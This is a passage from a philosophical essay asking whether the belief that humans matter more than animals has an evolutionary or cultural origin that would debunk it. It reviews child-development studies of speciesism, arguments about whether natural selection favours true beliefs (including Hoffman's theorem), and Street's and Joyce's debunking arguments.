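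In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of experiment to children, using a story about magical snow. Long ago, the snow made some humans and some monkeys very clever and others much less so, and their descendants inherited the change. The clever humans and monkeys can speak, solve hard puzzles and plan ahead. The others can't, but all feel pain and emotion equally. Participants then chose which sinking boat to save, with one passenger in each. The American study had 58 children and 64 adults, and the Spanish one had 94 children and 91 adults. The children were 6 to 10 years old.

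The table shows the average choices on a scale from −1 (everyone saves the person) to 1 (everyone saves the monkey).

| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever person or less clever monkey | −0.77 | 0.12 | −0.71 | −0.27 |
| Clever person or equally clever monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Less clever person or equally less clever monkey | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
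| Less clever person or clever monkey | −0.16 | 0.05 | −0.16 | 0.19 |
| Clever person or monkey cleverer than any human | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

The second and third rows are the direct tests of speciesism, because the two passengers differ only in species. Adults in both countries clearly favoured the person, while the children had a much weaker preference or none. The gap between children and adults was statistically significant in every row except the fourth, where it was significant only in Spain. Caviola and colleagues conclude that children are less speciesist than adults, and that this isn't just because the two groups value intelligence differently.

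Children may tend to treat the two sides of any dilemma as equal, whoever is in the boats, which could push their averages towards zero and make them look less speciesist than they are. In Spain, for example, adults preferred to save five less clever people over one clever person, but the children showed no reliable preference. Indecision can't explain the last row, though, where children in both countries favoured the exceptionally clever monkey. The setting could also have made a difference in the American study, since researchers read the story aloud to the children while adults read it online. But the Spanish researchers tested everyone in person and found similar results.

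Four extra dilemmas in the Spanish study produced a result that Caviola and colleagues find harder to interpret. When participants had to choose between one person and five monkeys, children and adults did not differ significantly. The adults even leaned slightly towards saving five clever monkeys over one clever person, so their preference for humans was far from absolute. The researchers also acknowledge that it's risky to generalise from two Western countries to children everywhere.

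### When the preference appears

McGuire, Palmer and Faber (2022), in *The Development of Speciesism*, compared 479 people in England. Their results suggest that the adult view is in place by about age 18. On a seven-point scale, speciesism averaged 2.03 among children aged about 9 to 11, 2.56 among people aged 18 to 21, and 2.42 among those aged 29 to 59. The differences are modest, and several of the statements used to measure speciesism were about things like circuses and medical tests rather than how much weight interests should get.

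The change is clearer in the answers about pigs. Children thought humans should treat pigs as well as they treat other people, but both adult groups thought pigs deserved worse treatment than people or dogs. Yet 87 per cent of the children ate meat. If discomfort about eating meat causes speciesism, it seems to have had little effect on them so far, perhaps because they hadn't thought much about where meat comes from.

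All of these studies compare different people of different ages. Older adults might be more speciesist because they grew up when people cared less about animals, not because of their age. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the 18-year-olds in England had grown up only a few years before the children. But the coronavirus lockdown prevented McGuire and colleagues from testing adolescents as planned, so their data don't cover the years in which most of the change may happen. Later research that Caviola and colleagues cite suggests that people start to give animals less moral worth during adolescence.

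Other studies find a preference for humans at a younger age. In *How Children and Adults Value Different Animal Lives* (2021), Henseler Kozachenko and Piazza asked English schoolchildren to rank nineteen species, including humans, by which they would give a life-saving medicine first. Children aged 6 to 8 put the dog first, but those aged 8 to 10 put humans first, as adults did. A ranking doesn't show how much more the older children valued humans, but it suggests the change may begin at around 8, within the age range where Wilks and colleagues found no trend.

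Neldner, Crimston and colleagues (2018), in *The developmental origins of moral concern*, found signs of the preference at an even younger age. They asked 151 children aged 4 to 10 to place 24 pictures on a mat with three circles, for things they cared about a lot, a little or not at all. Even the younger children cared somewhat more about humans than about other forms of life. The gap was nearly three times as large among the older children (0.57 against 0.20 on the statistical model's scale). Neldner and colleagues suggest that children may increasingly learn to see humans as "special" and other animals as all alike.

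These results are evidence that young children have some preference for humans. They are compatible with the dog results, because the pictures of other living things included beetles and trees as well as pets. Neldner and colleagues also worried that young children might put a picture in the middle simply because it was familiar or because they liked it. *I May Not Like You, but I Still Care* (Neldner, Wilks and colleagues, 2022) repeated the task with 281 Australian children and found that they distinguished caring about something from liking it or knowing about it. But caring is not quite a judgment about moral importance, since a child can care more about a grandmother than a stranger without thinking that the grandmother matters more.

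Together, the studies suggest that a mild preference for humans may exist by about age 4 and that it becomes much stronger later. In their review, *How Do Children Value Animals?*, Neldner and Wilks conclude that children at first give animals a high moral standing, which falls from late childhood into adulthood.

### Why late does not mean learned

The strong preference appears late, but this does not show that it comes from culture. Many evolved traits, such as adult teeth, beards and sexual desire, also appear years after birth. A preference for one's own species could in principle mature in the same way.

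*When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) describes a theory in which children first develop a motive to help anyone in need and later develop ways of controlling whom they help, for example by favouring those who are likely to help them in return. If natural selection shaped both stages, older children might become less generous to animals partly because of an evolved pattern of development.

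Young children's generosity toward animals may also be partly learned. Marshall and colleagues point out that parents and teachers often tell small children to care for everyone. City children mostly meet animals as pets or as friendly characters in books and films, and few of them know how farms and laboratories treat animals. A five-year-old who would save a dog before a man has had years of these influences, so we can't treat that choice as human nature unaffected by culture. Research on infants might help, but Marshall and colleagues say there isn't yet enough of it to support strong claims about where moral concern starts.

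Dahl and Killen (2018), in *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality*, would reject the choice between "innate" and "learned", because they hold that genes and environment both contribute to every change in development. This seems right, but we can still ask whether children would come to put humans first in almost any society, or only in societies that teach it.

Comparing cultures is the obvious way to find out. Marshall and colleagues made such a comparison for a different subject, the duty to help another person. Younger children in Germany, the United States, India, Japan and Uganda thought that parents, friends and strangers all had to help a child in need. Older children in Germany and the United States thought that only parents had to. In India and Japan, older children generally still included friends and strangers, and in Uganda, older children were even more likely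 than younger ones to include them. So concern for strangers doesn't shrink with age everywhere, and culture evidently has a large influence on whether it does.

There is no comparable evidence about the priority of humans over animals, because nearly all the studies took place in Western countries. Wilks and colleagues suggest studying children who see people using animals from an early age. If these children put humans first at a younger age than city children do, that would favour a social explanation.

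Researchers have wide cross-cultural evidence about a different belief, that humans have unique mental capacities. Neldner and colleagues (2026), in *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness*, questioned 1,025 children and adolescents and 190 adults from 33 communities. Most participants thought that animals have thoughts and feelings, but in every society they denied that animals have *human-like* thoughts. This belief appeared early and hardly changed with age. Views about human-like feelings varied more between cultures.

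The belief that animals think differently from us has the pattern people usually associate with an evolved trait, but even this is weak evidence of an evolved bias. Children everywhere can see that animals don't talk or build schools, so they may have reached the same conclusion because it is true. The human-priority belief, that animals matter much less than we do, has not shown the same pattern in tests so far. People seem to adopt it well after they are convinced that animals think differently.

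Evolution may also have supplied only a general tendency to favour one's own group, as Jaquet supposes in the argument from tribalism, and left culture to apply it to animals. In the 2018 study by Neldner and colleagues, children cared more about members of their own group than about outsiders, and there was no sign that this difference changed between the ages of 4 and 10. Over the same years, the gap between their concern for humans and for other living things widened. We would expect this if favouritism comes first and children only later learn to think of humanity as a group that excludes animals. A small child's group may be the household, including the dog. But the study didn't test this idea, and the gap could have widened for other reasons.

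### What each origin does to the causal premise

The research on children gives the least support to the idea that evolution produced a specific preference for the human species. Caviola and colleagues mention some possible advantages of this preference, such as closer ties between kin and better cooperation. If it did evolve, the belief that humans are special would have a directly evolutionary cause, and the debunker could then ask whether natural selection would have favoured true beliefs about who matters. But to fit the research on children, defenders of this idea have to say either that the preference matures late or that evolution explains only the mild bias of early childhood. In the latter case, something else has to explain why most adults would save one person before a hundred dogs.

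If evolution supplied a general group bias and culture directed it at animals, the causal premise has an evolved part and a cultural part. The debunker has to show that neither part responds to moral truth, not just the evolved one, because a society might direct an unreliable tendency at the right target. As with Joyce's "concept pill", whether the resulting beliefs are justified depends on people's surroundings.

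A purely social origin could debunk the belief too. A society that depends on farming benefits from teaching its children that animals matter less, whether or not that is true. McGuire, Piazza and colleagues (2026), in *The development of humans' moral views of other animals*, also connect adults' human-centred judgments with the use of animals as a resource. If such benefits fully explain the belief, people have no more reason to trust it than if they had learned it from an advertisement.

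But most of us also learned true things from our society, such as that the earth goes round the sun and that slavery is wrong. A defender of human priority can say that adults have come to understand something that small children don't, as we normally assume when adults and children disagree. Children are not ideal judges of animals. In the ranking study by Henseler Kozachenko and Piazza, the youngest children relied heavily on how beautiful they found an animal, and children generally thought that larger animals feel less pain when hit or kicked.

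The defender still has to say what the adults have understood. It doesn't seem to be a fact about animal minds, because children and adults rated the minds of dogs and pigs similarly, and the person and the monkey in the magical-snow story were equally intelligent. It would have to be a moral insight. The English results about pigs make this harder to believe, because the adults thought that pigs deserved worse treatment than dogs, though the two animals are similar in many ways. People in England eat pigs but not dogs, so self-interest explains that difference better than insight does. It may not explain why adults put humans above dogs as well.

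If the belief has a purely social origin, its critics can blame a particular kind of teaching rather than claim that evolution makes our minds unreliable. This leaves them less open to the objection that their argument also discredits the theory of evolution. But they can no longer claim that everyone's belief has the same unreliable source. They would need to examine what each society teaches and why, and their argument would not apply to someone who came to believe in human priority without that teaching.

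## When natural selection favours true beliefs

Even if evolution gave people a tendency to put humans first, a debunker must still defend the epistemic premise, that this origin is a bad guide to the truth. Many philosophers have thought natural selection is a good guide. Nanay (2023), in *The selective advantage of representing correctly*, quotes W. V. Quine's remark that creatures who keep drawing the wrong conclusions have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die out before reproducing their kind". Others reply that selection favours useful behaviour, and that false beliefs can be useful too. Each side is right about some beliefs, so we need to know which side is right about the human-priority belief.

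### From behaviour to belief

Selection favours inherited traits that lead their bearers to leave more offspring. A belief can affect how many offspring an animal leaves only by affecting what the animal does, so selection acts on beliefs only through behaviour, which depends on several beliefs and desires at once. Nanay imagines someone who correctly believes that there is a tiger ahead, but isn't protected by this belief because he also thinks that tigers are playful and love to be teased. Someone else mistakes a chocolate cake for a tiger, but gets a good meal because he also wrongly believes that tigers are delicious.

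We therefore can't infer much about a creature's survival from whether any single belief is true. But a creature can't count on its mistakes cancelling out like this every day, so it is more useful to ask whether selection favours generally reliable ways of forming beliefs.

### Better safe than sorry

The philosopher Stephen Stich argued that natural selection often doesn't favour true beliefs, because some errors do much more harm than others. Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. If it stays and there is a predator, it loses 100 units of fitness. If it flees and there is no predator, it loses 1 unit, the value of the feeding time it gave up. In the other two cases it loses nothing. If *p* is the probability of a predator, the animal loses 100*p* units on average by staying and 1 − *p* by fleeing. Fleeing is better when 100*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is greater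 than 1/101, or just under 1 per cent.

When an animal flees right at this threshold, there is no predator 100 times out of 101. It loses 100 units in total to those false alarms, exactly what it saves the one time the predator is real. Psychologists call this kind of trade-off error management.

Nanay follows the philosopher Christopher Stephens in calling this the "better safe than sorry" argument, and illustrates it with two mice. One mouse runs from anything that approaches, including the shadow of a plane. The other waits until it can smell a cat and see whiskers. The calm mouse is right more often, but if some nearby cats have no whiskers, it is the one that gets eaten. If food is scarce and running burns a lot of energy, the jumpy mouse does worse.

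Part of the difficulty is that "reliable" has two meanings, which Nanay takes from Peter Godfrey-Smith. A mouse has high *Cartesian* reliability if there is usually a cat when it believes there is one. It has high *Jamesian* reliability if it usually believes there is a cat when there is one. The jumpy mouse has low Cartesian reliability but high Jamesian reliability. An animal with a small brain usually has to give up some of one kind to get more of the other, and the best balance depends on where it lives.

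The argument shows that selection can produce minds that are often wrong, but that doesn't make the process off-track, because the jumpy mouse's alarm does respond to cats. Suppose a cat is nearby for one minute in every thousand, and the alarm sounds in all of those minutes and a tenth of the others. About 99 per cent of the alarms are false, but a cat is still about ten times as likely to be nearby when the alarm sounds as it is in general.

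The same is true of some distorted perceptions. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) describes an example from Christopher Peacocke, in which a prey animal sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away and survives better because of it. If the animal underestimates every distance by a third, it is always wrong about how far away things are, but it can still tell near from far. So showing that evolution exaggerated the human-priority belief isn't enough to debunk it.

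### Cautious actions without false beliefs

The mouse also may not need a false belief to run. It could correctly judge that there is a 2 per cent chance of a cat and flee because that risk is too high. Similarly, people who buy fire insurance don't believe that their houses will burn down. On this view, selection can make an animal act cautiously while leaving its beliefs accurate.

Watching a mouse run won't tell us whether it believes a cat is coming or has a policy of running just in case. In a very simple creature, with one internal state for each response, there may be no difference between the two. The difference matters more when a creature uses the same belief for several decisions. Suppose a lizard loses 1 unit of fitness by running needlessly, 50 by shedding its tail needlessly, and 100 by being caught. Running is worthwhile once the probability of a predator exceeds 1/101, but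 shedding the tail is worthwhile only above 1/3. A lizard that becomes convinced of a predator at every rustle will shed its tail needlessly, while one that estimates the probability accurately can run at 2 per cent and keep its tail.

Christopher Stephens modelled creatures with separate beliefs and desires in a 2001 paper, *When is it Selectively Advantageous to Have True Beliefs?* He concluded that in a broad range of circumstances, though not all, selection favours reliable ways of forming beliefs. The separation matters because desires can then reflect how bad an error would be, so beliefs need only reflect how likely it is.

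Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, consider simpler creatures whose beliefs lead straight to action. If all of them face the same question, and a true answer always benefits them more than a false one, the creature with the fewest errors does best. When creatures ask different questions, one that makes more errors can do better. In their example, one frog can tell only whether a small dark object is present, not whether it is a fly or a metal pellet. It is never wrong about this, but it eats flies and pellets alike. A second frog tries to tell flies from pellets and sometimes confuses them, but it avoids eating whatever it takes for a pellet.

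In one of their cases, pellets are five times as common as flies, and a frog loses 80 by eating a pellet and gains 2 by eating a fly. The second frog then does better even if it mistakes flies for pellets, and pellets for flies, 99 per cent of the time, because avoiding an occasional pellet is worth more than all the flies it misses. It would do better still to believe the opposite of what it does believe. In a less extreme case, a frog that is right 80 per cent of the time makes more errors than the frog that can't tell the difference, but it also knows more about what it is eating. Counting false beliefs is therefore a poor way to judge whether a mind is in touch with the facts.

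### False beliefs that help

In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), McKay and Dennett looked for false beliefs that are adaptive in themselves. This was a change of emphasis for Daniel Dennett, who had written in 1987 that natural selection guarantees that most of an organism's beliefs will be true, and that exceptions are rare. McKay and Dennett set aside false beliefs caused by a breakdown, such as a delusion after a brain injury. Among the false beliefs of a healthy mind, they excluded mere side effects of a useful system and anything they could redescribe as a cautious policy, which rules out the jumpy mouse.

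After considering several candidates, they concluded that only positive illusions passed. These are flattering errors about oneself, such as thinking that one is more able, or has better prospects, than the evidence suggests. A person who overrates their chances may try harder, recover faster from failure and persuade other people to back them. These benefits come from the belief itself, and an accurate estimate would not produce them. The error has to stay within limits, though. A hunter may gain from being a little overconfident with a spear, but not from thinking he can outrun a lion.

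The belief that humans are special is certainly flattering, and Darwin put it down to arrogance, but it doesn't obviously give anyone an advantage over other people. It flatters my rivals as much as me, unlike a positive illusion about myself, which can help me compete with them. If the belief helped our ancestors, it probably did so by changing how they treated animals or one another.

### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

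The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman goes much further than Stich and argues that evolution has hidden reality from us almost completely. His main support is a theorem that he and his co-authors set out in a 2017 draft. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (this is Kyle Stephens, not Christopher), imagine creatures competing for territories or foods. Each creature has a limited number of percepts, the different ways things can look or smell to it, and different states of the world can produce the same percept. The creatures know how likely each state is, given what they perceive, and how much each state is worth to them. They then follow one of two strategies:

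- *Truth.* The creature works out which state of the world is most likely, assumes that this is the actual state, and values the option accordingly.
- *Fitness-only.* The creature averages the value of all the possible states, weighted by how likely they are, and doesn't settle on any one of them.

Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods and two signals, which we can think of as smells. The table shows how common each food is, what it is worth, and how likely it is once the creature has noticed a smell.

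| Food | How common | Value | Probability given smell A | Probability given smell B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1/7 | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| Fair | 3/7 | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| Poor | 3/7 | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

Smell A most likely comes from the fair food and smell B from the poor food. The Truth creature treats these guesses as facts and picks A, since the fair food is worth 4 and the poor food 3. But the average value of A is (1 × 20 + 9 × 4 + 3 × 3)/13 = 5, while that of B is (1 × 20 + 1 × 4 + 3 × 3)/5 = 6.6. The Fitness-only creature picks B and does better, because B offers a larger chance of the excellent food.

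The theorem generalises this. If a creature has *n* percepts, then over all possible ways of assigning values and probabilities to states of the world, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with a probability of at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), which is 60 per cent for 6 percepts and 98 per cent for 101. Strict dominance means that, in a very large population, Fitness-only eventually drives Truth to extinction.

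In the proof, Fitness-only always picks the option with the highest average value, so Truth can't beat it in a single choice and can match it only by picking an option of equal average value. The bound comes from estimating how often the two strategies choose the same percept. Prakash and colleagues divide the *n* ways of agreeing by the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ways of pairing up percepts, which gives 2/(*n* − 1).

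This step is doubtful. The *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs are pairs of *different* percepts, so they don't include the cases of agreement. With two percepts, as in the food example, the formula gives agreement an impossible probability of 2. The count also treats the two strategies' choices as unrelated, although both use the same values and probabilities. If only one state of the world could produce each percept, the two strategies would always agree, however many percepts there were. So the bound doesn't reliably measure how often Fitness-only wins, although Truth never does better on average in a single choice.

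Another problem is what the strategies represent. The Truth creature throws away most of what it knows by treating its best guess as certain. The Fitness-only creature uses the probability of *every* state of the world, so it has the fuller picture. It is like the lizard that estimates the danger accurately and then considers the consequences. Prakash and colleagues explain that they gave both creatures this knowledge to compare them on equal terms, and that they don't think real perception involves inferences about an objective world at all. That may be so, but the theorem can't show it, because the winning strategy depends on information about the world.

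### Creatures with more than one goal

Hoffman concludes that perception resembles a computer desktop. A blue rectangular icon lets you open a file, but there is nothing blue or rectangular inside the computer. In *Objects of consciousness*, Hoffman and Prakash (2014) likewise say that something in the world makes us see a lion, but that it almost certainly doesn't resemble one. They discuss the objection that seeing the truth helps you survive when a tiger is charging at you. They can reply that an icon that makes you run is enough for survival.

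This is plausible for a creature that uses each percept for one purpose. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) considers a creature that uses a percept for several purposes. Its example is a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. To lay its eggs, the frog only needs to tell moderately salty pools from the rest, so very fresh and very salty pools can look the same to it. But if the best food is in fresh water, the frog also needs to tell fresh pools from very salty ones.

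To test this, Berke and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 creatures choosing among resources in quantities from 1 to 11. Each creature saw every quantity as either red or green. The researchers counted a creature's perception as veridical, or accurate, if the colours followed the real order, with all the smaller quantities in one colour and all the larger ones in the other. In each generation, the creatures made 100 choices, and those that collected more had more offspring, which inherited their colour scheme with occasional mutations. Each task set how much each quantity was worth. A creature always knew which task it faced, but it couldn't change how it saw the quantities to suit the task.

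After 1,500 generations with a single task, accurate perception was the most common type in only 8 per cent of the simulations, much as Hoffman had found. This rose to 12 per cent with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000. The creatures needed far fewer tasks if the tasks were different enough. With just two tasks whose payoffs hardly overlapped, accurate perception won in every simulation, and when the payoffs overlapped by about half, it won in 91 per cent. This happened even though about 99 per cent of the possible colour schemes were inaccurate, so the creatures started out mostly wrong and most mutations made them worse.

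Berke and colleagues conclude that humans "perceive the world as it is, after all", which is more than they showed. Their creatures got the order of eleven quantities roughly right, in two colours, but this is no evidence either way about whether space is really as it looks. The result also depends on assuming that similar quantities usually have similar payoffs and that perception stays fixed when goals change, though psychologists disagree about how fixed perception is. Berke and colleagues allow that a dung beetle, which may have only one use for its ball of dung, could see the world in Hoffman's way.

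Dalla Riva's mathematical proof in *Between Interface and Truth* has since made the limits clearer. When a creature uses one fixed way of perceiving for many tasks, selection favours keeping exactly the distinctions that matter to at least one task, as far as the creature's capacity allows. Losing any other distinction does not reduce its fitness. Hoffman's theorem covers the special case of a single task. Angelucci and colleagues, in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, reach a related result that in changing environments, information that looks useless now may raise fitness later, at least up to a point.

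Nanay argues that some perceptions have to be accurate in almost any environment, because an animal can't eat an apple without knowing where it is, how big it is and roughly how much it weighs. An object's location matters for nearly everything an animal might do with it. And if the animal usually gets the location right wherever the object is, it can't often perceive the object as being somewhere it isn't, so the two kinds of reliability no longer conflict. Nanay admits that accuracy can still be fatal on a particular occasion, such as when it lets you catch a hand grenade. But you need the same ability to duck, and over a lifetime you are better off with it.

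### Does the theorem undermine itself?

Hoffman's conclusion also threatens evolutionary theory, which he uses to reach it. In a handbook chapter, he argues from the theorem that space, time and shape are not suitable terms for describing objective reality. But evolutionary theory is about organisms that live in space, change over time and compete for physical resources. Biologists support it with fossils, experiments and measurements, all of which they have to perceive. If those perceptions don't describe reality, it is unclear why we should believe that our minds evolved. In *Hoffman's Conscious Realism*, Allan (2022) argues for similar reasons that Hoffman's theory refutes itself, and *Fusions of Consciousness*, which Hoffman co-wrote, also raises the difficulty.

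One defence is that the theorem needs only the abstract core of Darwin's theory. Prakash and colleagues say they assume "universal Darwinism", roughly the idea that selection works on anything that makes imperfect copies of itself, whatever it is made of. The proof has no premises about fossils or space. But the theorem is about possible competitors. We can apply it to human perception only if we have evidence that our ancestors were competitors of that kind, and that evidence comes from fossils and the rest of biology.

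Another defence treats the argument as a test of its opponents' assumptions. According to the abstract of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, as published in 2021, a strategy that ignores the truth does better *if* perception involves inference to states of the objective world. It is legitimate to assume a view in order to show that it leads to trouble. But a conflict between evolution and accurate perception would show only that they can't both be right, not that perception is the one to give up. Berke's simulations suggest that they needn't conflict.

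Alvin Plantinga has raised a broader version of this worry, which applies to anyone who believes that unguided evolution produced our minds. Boudry and Vlerick reply to him in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*. A critic of the human-priority belief can avoid Hoffman's difficulty by accepting that selection made us fairly good at seeing where things are and what animals do, and arguing only that there was no similar selection pressure to be good at judging how much animals matter.

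### Would it have helped to be right about who matters?

Selection favours accurate beliefs when the success of an action depends on the facts believed. We can test a particular belief by asking whether it would have served our ancestors just as well if the facts had been different. Running from leopards would have wasted energy if there had been no leopards, so selection tended to favour accurate beliefs about them.

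Natural selection favours many true beliefs about animals because mistakes about them can threaten survival. A hunter who thinks that deer are deaf goes hungry, and someone who underestimates how well a wolf pack works together may not survive. So the belief that humans have capacities other animals lack is at least partly the kind of belief that experience corrects. The correction is weaker when mistakes do little harm to the person who makes them. A farmer with penned pigs loses little by thinking that pigs are stupid, which may be one reason meat-eaters can underrate the minds of the animals they eat.

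The human-priority belief seems to fail the test. Putting other humans first had advantages, since they could be relatives, return favours, help defend the camp or take revenge. A pig could do none of these things. But those advantages would have been the same if a pig's pain mattered as much as a similar human pain. In Dalla Riva's terms, no task our ancestors faced depended on the difference, so selection could not preserve it. The cosmic belief fails in much the same way, because any comfort or solidarity that people gained from thinking the world was made for them didn't depend on whether it was.

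Error management makes this worse. An ancestor who gave too little weight to another human's interests risked losing an ally or making an enemy. One who gave too little weight to a pig's interests usually lost nothing, and one who gave them too much weight lost a meal. These unequal consequences all favoured putting humans first. But if undervaluing the pig was a moral mistake, it mostly harmed the pig and did not reduce the number of children the believer had. The mouse's false alarms are different, because the mouse itself is harmed if it misses a cat.

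A defender of human priority can object that we can't change the moral facts while leaving everything else alone. If humans matter more, something about them must make them matter more. Suppose it is the ability to cooperate and keep agreements. Our ancestors had good reason to notice who could do that, so selection would have led them to favour the right creatures, even if for selfish reasons.

This is possible, but it relies on the claim that being able to cooperate makes one's interests count for more, and natural selection gives us no reason to believe that claim. Most people don't apply it to infants or to people with severe disabilities. Others could say that the capacity to suffer is what matters, in which case selection led our ancestors to favour the wrong thing. We need moral arguments to decide between these views, and the defender can't support those arguments by appealing to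 how obvious it feels that humans come first.

All this assumes that selection shaped the belief, which the research on children gives only limited support. The test also shows only that selection didn't reward being right about who matters. People could still work out who matters by using abilities that selection favoured for other purposes, such as the ability to notice that an animal is in pain or that two of their own judgments conflict.

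## Why an off-track origin would weaken a belief, and by how much

Suppose natural selection gave people a tendency to put humans first, but never favored them for being right about it. We still need an argument that they should give up the belief or hold it less firmly. Sharon Street and Richard Joyce made such arguments prominent in 2006, though theirs concerned morality as a whole. Philosophers have since tried to say exactly what is wrong with a belief that has this kind of history, and their answers have different consequences for the belief that humans matter more.

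### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues against realists about value, who hold that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitudes. She starts from the claim that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Almost everywhere, people think they have reason to survive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem drawn to protect their young and to help those who have groomed them.

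Street thinks selection acted on simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks. She doesn't claim that anyone inherits a belief such as "one ought to help those who help you", but the simpler tendencies later influenced the judgments of creatures that could reflect. If we had evolved to live like lions, men might feel that killing another man's children was sometimes called for, and our considered morality would probably be different too. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and that culture and reflection also shape our values.

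Realists have to say how evolution's influence on our value judgments relates to the truth about value. If they say there is no relation, our judgments could match the truth only by luck, just as a boat steered by wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck. Because there are a huge number of possible values, most of our value judgments would probably be wrong, which few realists want to accept.

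A realist might reply that we can correct for selection's influence by thinking carefully. Street answers that when we reflect on our values, we always test some value judgments against others, so if selection has contaminated all of them, we are only testing contaminated judgments against each other. But her answer works only if the contamination is general. Someone who distrusts just the human-priority belief can still test it against other moral beliefs.

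Alternatively, realists can say that selection favoured true value judgments because grasping the truth was useful. Street calls this the *tracking account* and judges it as a scientific hypothesis. Its rival is the *adaptive link account*, on which value judgments helped our ancestors by connecting a situation with a useful response, much as a reflex pulls your hand away from a hot surface. Parents who thought they should care for their children did care for them, so more of those children survived, and this would have happened whether or not the thought was true.

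Street prefers the adaptive link account partly because it is simpler, since it doesn't need independent truths about value. It is also clearer. A creature that fails to notice a predator may get eaten, but nobody has explained what happens to a creature that fails to notice a truth about value. Finally, it explains judgments we have come to reject. People have a deep tendency to think outsiders deserve worse treatment, perhaps because their ancestors did better by helping relatives and people who could help them in return. A realist who thinks this judgment is false can't say selection favoured it for being true.

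Street thinks her account explains, among other judgments, our judgment that killing a human is much more serious than killing an animal. But she doesn't say whether we should treat it like the judgment about outsiders, which many of us now reject, or like the judgment that we should care for our children, which nearly everyone wants to keep. The dilemma doesn't help us decide, because it applies to both. Street avoids the dilemma by giving up realism. If our attitudes are the source of value, there is no independent truth about value that they could fail to match.

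### Joyce's argument

In *The Evolution of Morality*, Joyce suggests that the ability to think of actions as forbidden or required may have spread because it made our ancestors better at cooperating. People who think that stealing is forbidden have a firmer motive to avoid it than people who think it is only unwise, who may give in when they are unlikely to get caught. This explanation does not assume that any action really is forbidden. Joyce concludes that, unless we find some other evidence for them, our moral beliefs are no better justified than a belief about Napoleon that came from a pill. He recommends agnosticism about morality, whereas Street thinks this kind of scepticism is so implausible that realists should give up their realism to avoid it.

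Joyce contrasts morality with arithmetic. Suppose three lions are chasing you and two give up. If you conclude that it is safe to slow down, the third will eat you. We seem to have to assume that 1 + 1 really is 2 to explain why it was useful to believe so, but we can explain why it was useful to believe that stealing is wrong without assuming that it really is wrong.

The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane rejects this contrast in *Debunking Arguments*. He argues that if debunking arguments undermine our moral beliefs, they also undermine our mathematical beliefs, and that people who think otherwise may be confusing arithmetic with logic. We can describe the chase without mentioning numbers: there was a lion, and another, and yet another, and one of them is still coming. That description would still be true, and the lion just as dangerous, if numbers did not exist. Selection may therefore explain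 why we reason well about lions without explaining how we could know about numbers themselves. If so, anyone who rejects the human-priority belief only because selection couldn't respond to moral facts should be worried about mathematics as well.

### Would we believe it even if it were false?

According to Korman, in *Debunking arguments*, people also argue from a belief's explanation to a negative assessment of it in debates about colour, free will, religion and time. One principle that could justify this step is that we should give up beliefs that we discover to be insensitive. A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false.

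The argument from an off-track origin works well when a car's fuel gauge has stuck at half full. You believe that the tank is half full, but you would believe the same if it were empty, so you should stop relying on the gauge once you learn that it is stuck.

However, some insensitive beliefs are reasonable. In an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, you drop a bag of rubbish down the chute in your block of flats and believe that it will soon be in the basement. You would still believe this if the bag had got caught on the way down. Your belief is reasonable anyway, because bags hardly ever get caught.

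Necessary truths, such as those of arithmetic, could not have been false, and they cause the opposite problem. If you decide by tossing a coin to believe that 17 × 23 = 391, you have a terrible reason for a true belief, but there is no possible situation in which you believe it and it is false. Many realists think that basic moral principles are necessary too. Whether a particular lie is wrong depends on the circumstances, but if like interests deserve equal weight, they deserve it in every possible situation. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what people would have believed if the moral truth had been different.

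*Debunking, Supervenience, and Hume's Principle* explains Clarke-Doane's solution, which is to ask what we can intelligibly imagine rather than what could really have happened. We can imagine both that Hugh's bath matters more than Kate's nap and that it doesn't, even if one of these is impossible. If we imagine the moral truth changing while everything else stays the same, people would seemingly still believe that Hugh matters more. The human-priority belief is therefore insensitive in this sense. But so is the belief that agony is bad, since people would have hated agony whether or not it was bad. A principle that discredits both beliefs doesn't help someone who wants to defend animals by appealing to their suffering.

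Clarke-Doane and Baras (2020) offer a related, more useful idea in *Modal Security*. They propose that evidence can undermine a belief, rather than show it to be false, only if it gives us reason to think the belief is insensitive or unsafe. A belief is unsafe if the person could easily have been wrong. They offer this as a necessary condition for undermining, not a full account of it, and they think influential arguments against moral realism fail to meet it. For example, if agony is necessarily bad, and evolution could hardly have produced creatures that thought otherwise, then we could not easily have been wrong about it.

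The human-priority belief looks less secure on this test. If it comes from tribalism, it comes from a habit of mind that has also led many people to think their own race matters more. Someone who relies on that habit could easily form a false belief about who matters. A defender can reply that the line between humans and other animals is much more stable than the lines between races, so we should not judge one by the other. But stability is not enough, because people could be reliably wrong. Whether the belief is safe depends on how broadly we describe the process that produced it, and philosophers have no agreed way to decide this.

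### Does its truth help to explain the belief?

On another view, a belief is weakened if the facts it describes play no part in explaining why we hold it. The philosopher Matthew Bedke imagines Bea, who is convinced that a goblin war is raging around her. The goblins are immaterial and can't affect anything physical. Doctors then find a tumour pressing on part of her brain, where similar pressure has affected other patients in the same way. Bea should give up the belief, because the war seems real to her due to the tumour and not to any goblins.

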